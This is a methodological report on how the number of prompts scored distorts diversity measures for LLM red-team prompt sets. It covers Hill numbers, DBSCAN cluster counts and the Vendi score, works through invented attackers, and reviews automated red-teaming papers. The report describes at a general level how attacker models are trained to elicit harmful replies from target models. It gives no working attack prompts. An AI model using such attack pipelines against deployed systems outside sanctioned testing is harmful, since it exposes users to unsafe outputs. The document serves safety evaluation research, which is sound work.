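# How Sample Size Affects Diversity Scores for Red-Team Prompt Sets, and How Rarefaction Corrects for It

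## Red-team prompt sets and what a diversity score describes

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For a large language model, the attack is usually a text prompt, and the weakness is a harmful or unwanted reply. Developers use the prompts that work to judge how safe a model is and to train it to refuse similar requests. They want those prompts to be varied, and papers on red-teaming often report a diversity score, a single number for how varied a set of prompts is. Many of these scores depend on the number of prompts, so two published scores can differ only because one team scored 200 prompts and another scored 2,000. Ecologists had the same problem comparing species counts from samples of different sizes. One of their solutions is rarefaction, which compares samples at a common size.

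Many people still do red-teaming by hand. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, treat manual and automated red-teaming as complements, because people bring creativity and try inputs that real users are likely to type, while automated methods cover far more prompts. In automated red-teaming, a language model or some other procedure, called the attacker, writes the prompts. Each prompt goes to the model under test, called the target, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. If it is, the prompt is a success. The simplest pipeline generates many prompts and keeps the successes. More elaborate ones use the judge's verdicts to train the attacker, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each success and so shifts it towards the kinds of prompt that succeed.

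The judge is normally a model too. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 assigns to "unsafe" as a toxicity score. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a success when a classifier puts the probability of an unsafe reply above 0.5. The choice of judge greatly affects the number of successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same eight attacks on the same three models had an average success rate of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on which of three judging procedures was used.

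### Why developers want variety as well as success

The usual measure of an attacker's strength is the attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. An attacker can reach a high rate by finding one wording that works and repeating it, but the developer then learns about only one weakness. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of an attacker that is trained against a content-safety classifier and ends up eliciting only profanity, although the classifier can detect many other kinds of harm.

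Variety also matters when the target is retrained on the prompts. Zhao and colleagues took successful prompts from three attackers, paired them with refusals, mixed them with ordinary instructions and retrained the target on the result. The target trained on the most varied prompts resisted attack best on public red-teaming benchmarks. This is fairly weak evidence that variety was the cause, since the attackers also differed in method and the target was a small model of the GPT-2 family. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed only the diversity requirement from their search. It then found 39 validated vulnerabilities across four of six threat categories, compared with 47 across all six for the full version. These counts are small and come from a single target.

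### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

To score variety, a researcher has to decide how alike two prompts are. One approach counts shared words. Another uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called its embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists, and the usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity. For embeddings *u* and *v* it is

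cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* · *v* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |*u*| is the length of *u* as a vector. The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can fall as low as −1. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Suppose, for illustration, that an encoder gave only two, and that it produced these:

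| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| 1. "Pretend to be a rude pirate and insult my cooking." | (3, 4) |
| 2. "Act as an impolite pirate who hates my cooking." | (4, 3) |
| 3. "Translate this insult into French." | (4, −3) |

Each embedding has length 5. Prompts 1 and 2 have similarity (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, so they are nearly the same prompt. Prompts 1 and 3 have similarity (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and prompts 2 and 3 have similarity (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. The three distances are 0.04, 1 and 0.72, and their average, about 0.59, is a simple diversity score for the set. The score depends on the encoder as much as on the prompts. A different encoder might give more weight to the insults in prompts 1 and 3, which would lower the average.

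This measure clearly shows that reinforcement learning narrows the range of attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three separate runs, rewarding it only for success. The test used 26 target behaviours, which are harmful requests from a public list that the attacker must get the target to fulfil. During training, the share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0.04, 0.00 and 0.00 to 0.73, 0.58 and 0.81, while the average cosine distance between attacks on one behaviour fell from 0.221, 0.228 and 0.235 to 0.143, 0.137 and 0.143. Part of this fall may come from length, because the attacks grew longer and longer attacks were closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the trained attackers kept 67% to 72% of their original average distance, against 60% to 64% without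 the adjustment.

### A fixed set or the source behind it

Any diversity score is computed from a finite collection of prompts, here called a prompt set. The same score can be used to answer two different questions.

Someone who releases a dataset of red-team prompts may want to describe only how varied that dataset is. If it holds 500 prompts of 12 kinds, the number of kinds is 12, with no sampling error. A larger dataset may well contain more kinds, and a developer who trains on it benefits from them, so the count needs no correction for dataset size.

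A researcher who compares two attackers wants to know how varied each one's output is, beyond the prompts already collected. An attacker can keep writing prompts indefinitely, so the prompts on file are only a sample from a source. The source is the process that produces the prompts, such as an attacker with fixed weights, instructions and sampling settings. A small sample gives a misleading picture of the source's diversity because rare kinds of attack have probably not appeared in it yet.

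The number of strategy families in Tava's results can be read as a description of a set of prompts or as an estimate of what the attacker can produce. An automatic procedure sorted each successful attack into one of seven families, such as role play or a request for the content in another format. Across the three runs, the untrained attackers had 20 successes on the test behaviours, which fell into three families with 13, 6 and 1 prompts. The first three rounds of attack generation in each run then gave 541 successes, which covered all seven families. "Three families" describes the 20 prompts exactly, but it is a poor estimate of what the untrained attacker can produce, because a family that made up 5% of an attacker's successes would be missing from 20 independent draws about 36% of the time.

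Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 14.4% of the 541 successes and none of the 20. If prompts were drawn independently at that rate, a set of 20 would contain no hypothetical framing only about 4% of the time. The attackers had already begun to change during those early rounds, and the requests differed too, but 20 prompts are too few to separate these explanations.

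Authors sometimes need both readings. Zhao and colleagues remark that the main output of their red team is data, not the trained attacker. This is the fixed-set reading, and it suits their retraining experiment, where the target learns from exactly the prompts collected. But their main results compare methods, and readers will take those scores as properties of each method. The source is then a whole training run, since the attacker's weights change while the prompts accumulate.

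Wang and colleagues report scores for a fixed file of prompts and for trained attackers in the same column. They sort prompts into a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, 154 cells in all, and report coverage, the percentage of cells with at least one prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the raw benchmark data cover 11% of the grid, or about 17 cells. For that target and those judges, 11% is the coverage of the whole file. An attacker trained by an earlier method, GFlowNets, covers 74% on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Wang and colleagues' own method covers 96%. These two figures measure only what the attackers had produced when the budget ran out. A longer run might well have filled more cells for the GFlowNets attacker, while an attacker at 96% has little room left. Wang and colleagues gave the trained methods equal numbers of evaluations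 and training steps, so those scores are at least comparable with each other, but a fixed file has no matching budget.

### Attempts, successes and prompts scored

Three counts are easy to confuse. Attempts are the prompts an attacker sends to the target. Successes are the attempts the judge marks as harmful, and the attacker's yield is the number of successes for a given number of attempts. The prompts scored are those included in the diversity calculation, which may be all the attempts, only the successes, or a subset of either.

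The same number of attempts rarely produces the same number of successful attacks. In Tava's experiment, each round of attack generation had 1,536 attempts, and successes ranged from 40 to 889. Wei and colleagues gave five methods the same query budget and counted 47, 23, 18, 12 and 5 validated vulnerabilities. In *AutoRed* (2025), three models generated prompts from a dataset of 50,000 items, and a verifier model discarded the weak ones. It kept 1,944 prompts from one model, 4,512 from another and none from the third, so a diversity score for the third would be meaningless.

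Whether this affects the score depends on which prompts a paper scores. Tava scores eight attacks per behaviour, successful or not, after removing refusals and texts of extreme length. This keeps the number nearly constant, at about 208 per test, but the result describes the variety of everything the attacker tries, including the failures. Zhao and colleagues score only successes. Their success rates run from 0.885 for an attacker trained purely for success down to 0.001 for an untrained model. With 512,000 attempts per run, the higher rate would give about 453,000 successes and the lower one between 250 and 770, allowing for rounding. The lower count is less than the 1,000 sentences on which they compute one of their measures, the Vendi score, which is an effective number of distinct items. The scored set can also change within a single project, as in the two versions of *PersonaTeaming*,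 a method that writes prompts in the voice of invented personas. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) computes a word-overlap score over all the rewritten prompts. The earlier *PersonaTeaming* (2025) pairs that score with an embedding distance among successful prompts only, so its two diversity figures cover different sets.

The meaning of "attempt" varies between papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a comparison between one attack that gets a single try per request and another that keeps the best of 392. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Two papers can therefore both report "successes out of 100 prompts" after making very different numbers of tries per prompt.

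The number of prompts scored usually differs between attackers for reasons that have little to do with variety, such as a stronger attacker, a weaker target, or a more lenient judge. Because many diversity scores grow with the size of the set, comparing attackers at equal numbers of attempts can also favor an attacker that produces more successful prompts. Some readers will want that and others will not, and the section on rarefaction discusses this choice.

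### Attackers A and B

The rest of the report uses one invented pair of attackers, for which the true variety is known. An attack type is a group of prompts that count as the same kind of attack, and each prompt is an independent draw from the attacker's types with these probabilities:

| Attacker | Attack types | Probability of each type | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 100% |
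| B, common types | 4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B, rare types | 40 | 0.005 | 20% |

Prompts of the same type are identical and have similarity 1, while prompts of different types have similarity 0. This rules out encoder error, leaving only the effect of sampling.

Attacker A has 10 types and attacker B has 44, though four of those 44 types make up most of B's prompts. If each attacker writes 20 prompts, A's set will contain about nine types on average and B's about eight. For someone who plans to use those 40 prompts, the counts are correct and A's set is slightly more varied. But as estimates of how many types each attacker has, the counts wrongly rank A above B.

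Real prompts fall between the two extremes. In Tava's experiment, the attacks that an untrained attacker wrote for one behaviour had an average similarity of nearly 0.8, so even unrelated wordings of the same request had much in common. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeded 0.95, and noted that paraphrases of a single template can fall below that threshold. The number of attack types therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

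## Hill numbers and cluster counts

The simplest way to score the variety of a prompt set is to count its attack types. This gives a type that makes up a fifth of an attacker's prompts the same weight as one that appears once in 200 prompts, so attacker B's many rare types put it far ahead of attacker A. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species and usually address it with Hill numbers, a family of diversity scores in which the order determines how much weight rare types get.

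### Orders 0, 1 and 2

Take a source with S types, where type i has probability pᵢ. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, define the Hill number of order q as

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where the sum runs over all types and q can be any number from 0 upwards. At q = 0 every term equals 1, so the sum is the number of types. At q = 1 the exponent would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how hard it is to predict the type of the next prompt. At q = 2 the formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent prompts have the same type.

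For attacker B the sum of squares is 4 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.005² = 0.161, and the entropy is 0.8 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 5.298 = 2.347.

| Order | Formula | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of types | 10 | 44 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 10 | 6.2 |

Which attacker counts as more varied depends on the order of the Hill number. At order 0, B has more than four times as many types as A. The two are almost level at order 1, and A is clearly ahead at order 2. The ranking switches at an order of about 1.04.

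A source with a Hill number of 6.2 is as varied as one with 6.2 equally common types, which is why ecologists speak of an effective number of types. When all types are equally common, as they are for A, Hill numbers of every order are the same. Hill numbers also have what Chao and colleagues call the doubling property: if two sources have the same Hill number and share no types, an equal mixture of them has twice that number. Most other diversity indices lack this property. Mixing A equally with another attacker that has ten different, equally common types raises every Hill number from 10 to 20. The entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.00, which a reader could mistake for a 30% gain in variety.

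*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) lists other conditions that ecologists have set for a diversity measure. For example, the score should not change when two identical species are merged or when the list of species is reordered. The paper cites a proof by Leinster that only Hill numbers meet all the conditions when different species count as completely dissimilar. Attack types are rarely that distinct, which is the main weakness of Hill numbers for prompts.

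For any source, the Hill number stays level or falls as the order rises, and it falls faster when the types are less even. Tava's 20 successes from untrained attackers, split 13, 6 and 1 among three families, have Hill numbers of 3, 2.2 and 1.9 at orders 0, 1 and 2. The single prompt in the third family adds 1 to the Hill number at order 0 but only about 0.2 at order 2.

Researchers disagree about which order to report. Chao and colleagues advise giving at least orders 0, 1 and 2. Pasarkar and Dieng call order 0 uninformative, but they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for their similarity-based scores because small orders pick up rare items. For red-teaming, order 0 seems natural for a developer who wants a list of weaknesses, since a single prompt can reveal one. Orders 1 and 2 better describe what an attacker usually writes, and they are much easier to estimate when the attacker has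 many rare types.

### What a small sample misses

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real attacker, so researchers usually put the observed shares into the formula, which gives the plug-in estimate. A type that has not yet appeared has an observed share of zero and adds nothing to it, however often the attacker might use that type later.

For order 0 the average shortfall is easy to work out. One prompt misses type i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so m independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m. Adding up each type's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected number of types in a set of m prompts:

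S(m) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m].

With 50 prompts, each of B's rare types has a 22% chance of appearing, so on average about 9 of the 40 turn up.

| Prompts scored | Expected types, A | Expected types, B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 43.7 |
| Whole source | 10 | 44 |

The two attackers appear equally varied at 30 prompts. A appears more varied in smaller sets, and B in larger ones. Going by the table, a researcher with 200 prompts from A and 20 from B would probably conclude that A has more types.

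A thousand prompts are enough here only because B's rare types are not very rare. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, constructed three artificial microbial communities and calculated how many species would appear in samples of up to 20,000 individuals. The community with the fewest species appeared the most diverse, and the one with the most, 20 times as many, appeared the least diverse. They also found that a real soil sample of 26,079 individuals from 2,880 species fitted communities of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 species equally well. A sample contains almost no information about types much rarer than one in the sample size, so no formula can recover their number from the data alone. Haegeman and colleagues therefore recommend orders 1 and 2 over the species count.

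### The shortfall at orders 1 and 2

The plug-in estimate of entropy is also too low on average. Suppose an attacker uses two equally likely types of prompt and a researcher scores two prompts. Half the time the prompts have different types, and the plug-in entropy is correct at ln 2, or 0.69. The other half of the time they have the same type and the plug-in entropy is 0, so the average is 0.35. The observed shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function, meaning its graph bends downwards, so the average of the entropies is lower than the entropy of the average shares. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove the general case using Jensen's inequality in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*.

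When each type has appeared many times, a short calculation gives the approximate size of the shortfall. In a set of n prompts, the observed share of type i varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The second derivative of −p ln p at pᵢ is −1/pᵢ. Half the product of these two quantities is −(1 − pᵢ)/(2n), and adding this up over all S types gives −(S − 1)/(2n). The average plug-in entropy is therefore too low by about

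(S − 1)/(2n).

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, trace this result to papers by Miller in 1955 and Basharin in 1959. They simulated sources with 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 equally likely types. The exponential of the plug-in entropy kept rising with the sample size, and it fell further below the true value for sources with more types. With 20,000 draws from the largest source, the average entropy is equivalent to only about 10,200 types.

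The formula gives a shortfall of 9/(2n) for attacker A and 43/(2n) for attacker B. At 1,000 prompts, these are 0.0045 and 0.0215, close to the exact average shortfalls of 0.0045 and 0.0224. At 20 prompts, the formula gives 1.075 for B, nearly twice the exact 0.559, because 20 prompts are too few for 44 types.

The next table gives the expected scores at orders 1 and 2. It uses the definition of Chao and colleagues, who compute the Hill number from the average number of types seen once, twice and so on.

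| Prompts scored | A, order 1 | B, order 1 | A, order 2 | B, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Whole source | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 6.2 |

At order 1, A is still ahead at 200 prompts, but B overtakes it by 1,000. At order 2, the ranking is correct at every size.

Chao and colleagues write that small samples distort Hill numbers less at higher orders. This is true for B, where 20 prompts recover 18% of the true value at order 0, 57% at order 1 and 79% at order 2. For A the percentages fall instead, from 88% to 77% to 69%. Twenty prompts are enough to find most of A's ten types, but some types appear more often than others by chance, and this unevenness lowers the Hill numbers at orders 1 and 2. Higher orders are therefore less affected by small samples when an attacker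 has many rare types, but not when it uses a few types about equally often.

The Miller–Madow correction adds (S − 1)/(2n) back to the entropy, but S is unknown. For B at 20 prompts, the uncorrected estimate is 6.0 effective types and the correct answer is 10.5. The correction gives 17.5 if S is set to its true value of 44, and 7.1 if S is set to the average number of types seen, 7.8. According to *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), reliable estimates need a sample much larger than the number of types even after the correction.

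*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in estimates of mutual information, which is a combination of entropies and cannot be negative. When samples often repeated the same categories, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. When repeats were scarcer, it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed one estimate down to −3.169 bits. Three other corrections also failed on such data, but they produced no impossible values to warn the researchers.

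These errors can affect published findings. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the adjectives in a language are associated with the gender of the inanimate nouns they modify. The study's score was the difference between two entropies, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. With a better estimator, the score fell from 20.0% to 11.4% for Italian and from 45.3% to 34.8% for Arabic, although the association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. The biases in the two entropies had not cancelled out. Biases can also fail to cancel when a researcher subtracts one attacker's diversity score from another's.

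### Cluster counts and DBSCAN

Real prompts do not come with type labels. One solution is to embed them, run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings and report the number of clusters. The cluster count is a Hill number of order 0, with the clusters as types. Like any type count, it depends on sample size, and it also depends on the algorithm's settings.

DBSCAN is an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, introduced it with two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. It works as follows:

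1. For each prompt, count the prompts within the radius, including the prompt itself.
2. If the count reaches the minimum, mark the prompt as a core point.
3. Put core points that lie within the radius of each other in the same cluster. Repeat until no more core points can join.
4. If a prompt is not a core point but lies within the radius of one, add it to that cluster as a border point. Treat all remaining prompts as noise, which belongs to no cluster.

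The radius limits the length of each link in the chain, not the width of the cluster, so two very different prompts can share a cluster if enough intermediate prompts connect them. In the Python library scikit-learn, *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN* defaults to a radius of 0.5, a minimum of 5 points and Euclidean (straight-line) distance. For embeddings of length 1, a radius of 0.3 links two core points if their cosine similarity is at least 0.955 with Euclidean distance, or at least 0.7 with cosine distance. Scikit-learn labels all noise points −1, so counting distinct labels gives one cluster too many whenever there is noise.

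Adding prompts can raise or lower the cluster count. Suppose prompts lie along a line, with a radius of 0.3 and a minimum of 3. Three prompts at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 form one cluster, and three at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 form another. Two more at 2.0 and 2.1 are too few to form a cluster, so they are noise. A new prompt at 2.2 would turn this pair into a third cluster. A new prompt at 0.45 would be within 0.3 of both 0.2 and 0.7. It would have three prompts within its radius, including itself, so it would be a core point and merge the first two clusters.

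The minimum can change the ranking of attackers even when no clusters merge. For attackers A and B, a cosine radius of 0.3 links only prompts of the same type, so a type becomes a cluster as soon as it has the minimum number of prompts. With a minimum of 1, the expected number of clusters equals the expected number of types in the earlier table. With the default minimum of 5 it is quite different:

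| Prompts scored | Expected clusters, A | Expected clusters, B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 26.4 |

B leads at 20 prompts, A leads at 50 and 200, and B leads again at 1,000. At 200 prompts, B's set contains about 29 types, but DBSCAN discards nearly all the rare ones as noise because they have fewer than five prompts each.

Merging is also likely with real prompts. If an attacker's prompts vary continuously between two topics, a large enough sample will fill the gap and merge the two clusters. A researcher could shrink the radius as the sample grows, and Ester and colleagues suggest choosing it from each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which generally gets smaller as the set grows. Two papers that follow this advice may therefore use different radii, and so count different kinds of type.

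### Why k-means cannot supply a count

K-means, another common algorithm, divides the prompts into k groups, each represented by its average point. The researcher chooses k beforehand, so the number of groups doesn't measure how varied the attacker's prompts are. If k is 50, any set with at least 50 distinct prompts normally ends up in 50 groups, whether it contains 50 kinds of attack or three.

Researchers can still use k-means to measure how evenly prompts are spread over a fixed set of groups, using a Hill number of order 1 or 2. To compare two attackers, they would need to assign both sets of prompts to the same groups. They can also choose k, the number of groups, from the data. Ester and colleagues describe a proposal by Ng and Han to try every k from 2 upwards and keep the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how well each point fits its own group compared with the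 next nearest group. This produces a count, but the best k can change with the number of prompts, so set size remains a problem.

### The cluster count in Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by counting DBSCAN clusters. For each of 14 categories of harm, it embeds 1,000 successful prompts and counts the clusters at a radius of 0.3, then averages the counts over the categories. Before taking the 1,000 prompts, it removes successes whose wording overlaps too much with earlier ones. The prompts are therefore not a random sample of the attacker's output, and the count is probably higher than a random sample would give.

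Two of their attackers differ only in their fine-tuning data. The first learned from 2,000 randomly chosen successful prompts per category, and the second from the 2,000 that remained after near-duplicates were removed from 5,000. The first scored 181.9 clusters and the second 346.4. When Hu and colleagues repeated the clustering with other radii, the counts changed, but the second attacker always had more clusters. This is good evidence that its lead does not depend on the choice of a 0.3 radius, at least over a middle range. At a very large radius, all prompts would fall into one cluster and both attackers would score 1.

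The test did not vary the minimum number of points, and Hu and colleagues do not report this setting or the distance measure. The minimum was almost certainly 1 or 2, because an average of 346 clusters among at most 1,000 prompts leaves fewer than three prompts per cluster, and a larger minimum would require many clusters to share border points. The metric must then count topics that appear in only one or two prompts, and such a count is especially sensitive to the number of prompts.

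The sets were not always the same size, because Hu and colleagues score however many successes there are when an attacker finds fewer than 1,000 in a category. They call a category covered when more than 10% of prompts succeed, and they generate at least 10,000 prompts per category, so every covered category should have a full set of 1,000. The first fine-tuned attacker covered 13 of the 14 categories and the second covered 12, so at most one of the first attacker's sets and two of the second's should have been smaller. Smaller sets would normally have lowered the second attacker's count, so set size does not explain its lead.

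The comparison with the attacker before fine-tuning is less certain. That attacker scored 196.1, against 321.0 for the version that Hu and colleagues present as better on every measure. The earlier attacker covered only nine of the 14 categories, so up to five of its sets may have held fewer than 1,000 prompts. If those five had been nearly empty, the other nine would have averaged about 305 clusters. They were probably not that small, but some of the gap in scores may come from the number of prompts scored.

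## The Vendi score and the number of prompts

Unlike a cluster count, the Vendi score doesn't require the researcher to decide where one kind of attack ends and another begins. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, defined it as an effective number of distinct items, calculated from the similarities between items without type labels. It extends the Hill number of order 1 and depends on sample size in much the same way, though the strength of this effect varies with the kernel and the encoder.

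### Building the score from three prompts

The calculation starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two items and equals 1 for an item and itself. Cosine similarity between embeddings is one example. For n prompts, the steps are:

1. Fill an n-by-n matrix K with the similarities, so that row i, column j holds the similarity of prompts i and j.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. Multiplying by a matrix changes the direction of most vectors, but it only stretches or shrinks some of them, called eigenvectors. An eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.
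4. Work out the entropy −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, counting 0 ln 0 as 0, and take its exponential.

The three prompts used earlier to explain cosine similarity, two about a rude pirate and one asking for a translation, give this matrix K:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Dividing K by 3 gives a matrix with eigenvalues 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Multiplying K/3 by the vector (0.96, 1, 0.28) confirms the largest, because the result, (0.64, 0.667, 0.187), is two-thirds of the original vector. That eigenvector has nearly all its weight on the two pirate prompts, and the eigenvector for 1/3 has nearly all its weight on the translation request. The entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3 = 0.637, and its exponential, the Vendi score, is 1.89. Under the interpretation in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic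 epidemiology* (2025), the set is as varied as 1.89 prompts with nothing in common.

Dividing K by n makes the eigenvalues add up to 1, as probabilities must, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal and each of the n diagonal entries of K/n is 1/n. For the entropy to be defined, the eigenvalues must also be non-negative, which holds for cosine similarity and for the Gaussian kernel described below. An improvised word-overlap score may produce negative eigenvalues.

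*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the score is 1 when all prompts are identical and n when every pair has similarity 0. For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A pair with cosine similarity −1 therefore also scores 1, like an identical pair, though text encoders rarely produce values that low.

One advantage of the Vendi score over the average distance between items is that duplicates lower it more clearly. Friedman and Dieng scored 2,500 molecules from each of eight generative models. A hidden Markov model had the third-highest average dissimilarity but the lowest Vendi score, 250.9, while the others scored 475 to 537. Its molecules were mostly unlike each other but included many clusters of exact or near copies.

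### Attackers A and B, and the family of orders

Prompts from attackers A and B have similarity 1 if they share a type and 0 if they do not. If we sort a set by type, K has square blocks of ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The block for a type with m prompts has one non-zero eigenvalue, m, and dividing by n gives m/n, the observed share of that type. Pasarkar and Dieng prove this for any collection made up of repeats of completely dissimilar items. Five prompts split 3, 1 and 1 among three types have eigenvalues 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a Vendi score of 2.59, which equals the order-1 Hill number of those shares.

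The order-1 figures given earlier for A and B are therefore also Vendi scores, or more precisely exponentials of the average log Vendi score. Their limits, 10 and 10.5, come from a version of the score that weights each type by its true probability. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) describes this version, which can be computed when the exact distribution is known, as the limit of the ordinary score as the number of samples grows.

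Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula in place of the type probabilities:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

For the three example prompts, the scores are:

| Order | What the formula becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of non-zero eigenvalues | 2 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ λᵢ² | 1.80 |
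| Infinity | 1 / largest eigenvalue | 1.50 |

Order 0 is almost useless for real embeddings. Different prompts nearly always get slightly different vectors, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of prompts or the length of the embedding, whichever is smaller. Order 2, also called the RKE score (for Rényi kernel entropy), can be computed without eigenvalues, as n² divided by the sum of the squared entries of K. Here that is 9/5. The sum includes each prompt's similarity with itself, which lowers the score in small sets, as the next section explains.

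Low orders give more weight to rare items, but very low orders can miss a rare class. Pasarkar and Dieng removed one shape that made up about 1% of 20,000 simulated copies of a small molecule. The scores at orders 0.5 and 1 changed substantially, while the scores at the lowest and highest orders barely changed. They concluded that very low orders detect a rare class only when the items within each class are very similar. An attacker that rewords its prompts freely creates a lot of variation within each attack type, so a very low order may mostly measure the rewording.

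### Why the expected score rises with the number of prompts

Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as n grows, provided the prompts are independent draws from one source and the kernel is of the kind described above.

The proof replaces K/n with a matrix C that has the same non-zero eigenvalues and therefore gives the same score. Each prompt has a matrix whose entries are the products of every pair of numbers in its embedding, scaled to length 1, and C is the average of these matrices over the set. C has d rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. For the three example prompts, C is a 2-by-2 matrix with eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3.

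Leaving out one prompt at a time from a set of n + 1 gives n + 1 smaller sets, each with its own C. Every prompt appears in exactly n of these sets, so the average of their C matrices is the C of the full set. Matrix entropy is concave, like ordinary entropy, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. The full set's log score is therefore at least the average log score of the smaller sets. Each smaller set is itself a random sample of n prompts, so the expected log score at n + 1 is at least as high as at n.

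The three example prompts show the inequality at work:

| Set | Vendi score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1 and 2 | 1.10 | 0.098 |
| Prompts 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.693 |
| Prompts 2 and 3 | 1.92 | 0.653 |
| Average of the three pairs | | 0.482 |
| All three prompts | 1.89 | 0.637 |

Two of the three pairs score higher than the full set. Adding prompt 2, a near-copy of prompt 1, to prompts 1 and 3 lowers the score from 2.00 to 1.89.

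An exact duplicate has the same effect. In the earlier example of an attacker with two equally likely types of prompt, a set of two prompts scores 2 if both types appear and 1 if not, for an average of 1.5. If a set already has both types, a third prompt must repeat one of them, and the score falls to 1.89. If a set has only one type, a third prompt is new half the time, which raises the score from 1 to 1.89. Among three-prompt sets, a quarter have one type and three-quarters have both, so the average rises to 1.67. Duplicates lower some scores, but the total gain from sets that add a second type is larger.

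*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a real case of such a drop. The order-2 score of 73 websites was 12.0, and leaving out one site at a time gave scores from 11.7 to 12.4. Adding one of the sites to the other 72 must therefore have lowered the score from 12.4 to 12.0. At order 2, the proof applies to the reciprocal of the score, so the average reciprocal never rises as the set grows.

The result concerns the average of the logarithm of the score, and the average of the score itself can behave slightly differently. It also assumes that all the prompts come from one unchanging source, which isn't true of prompts collected while an attacker trains. But the leave-one-out inequality holds for any fixed file of prompts, however they were collected, so random subsets of a file have a lower log score, on average, than the whole file. Pasarkar and Dieng mention scoring a random subset to approximate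 the score of a large collection with less compute, but this approximation will usually be too low.

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the shortfall. Farnia and colleagues also prove that a set's score stays near the average for sets of the same size, but that average may be far below the score of the source. Ten sets of 1,000 prompts can therefore have similar scores that are all too low. The guarantee is also loose. At 1,000 prompts, it ensures only that a score will be within a factor of about 1.9 of the typical value for that size 95% of the time. A simplified formula in the same paper gives 1.4, but it assumes that one prompt can change the log score by only half as much as it actually can.

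### The ceiling set by the encoder

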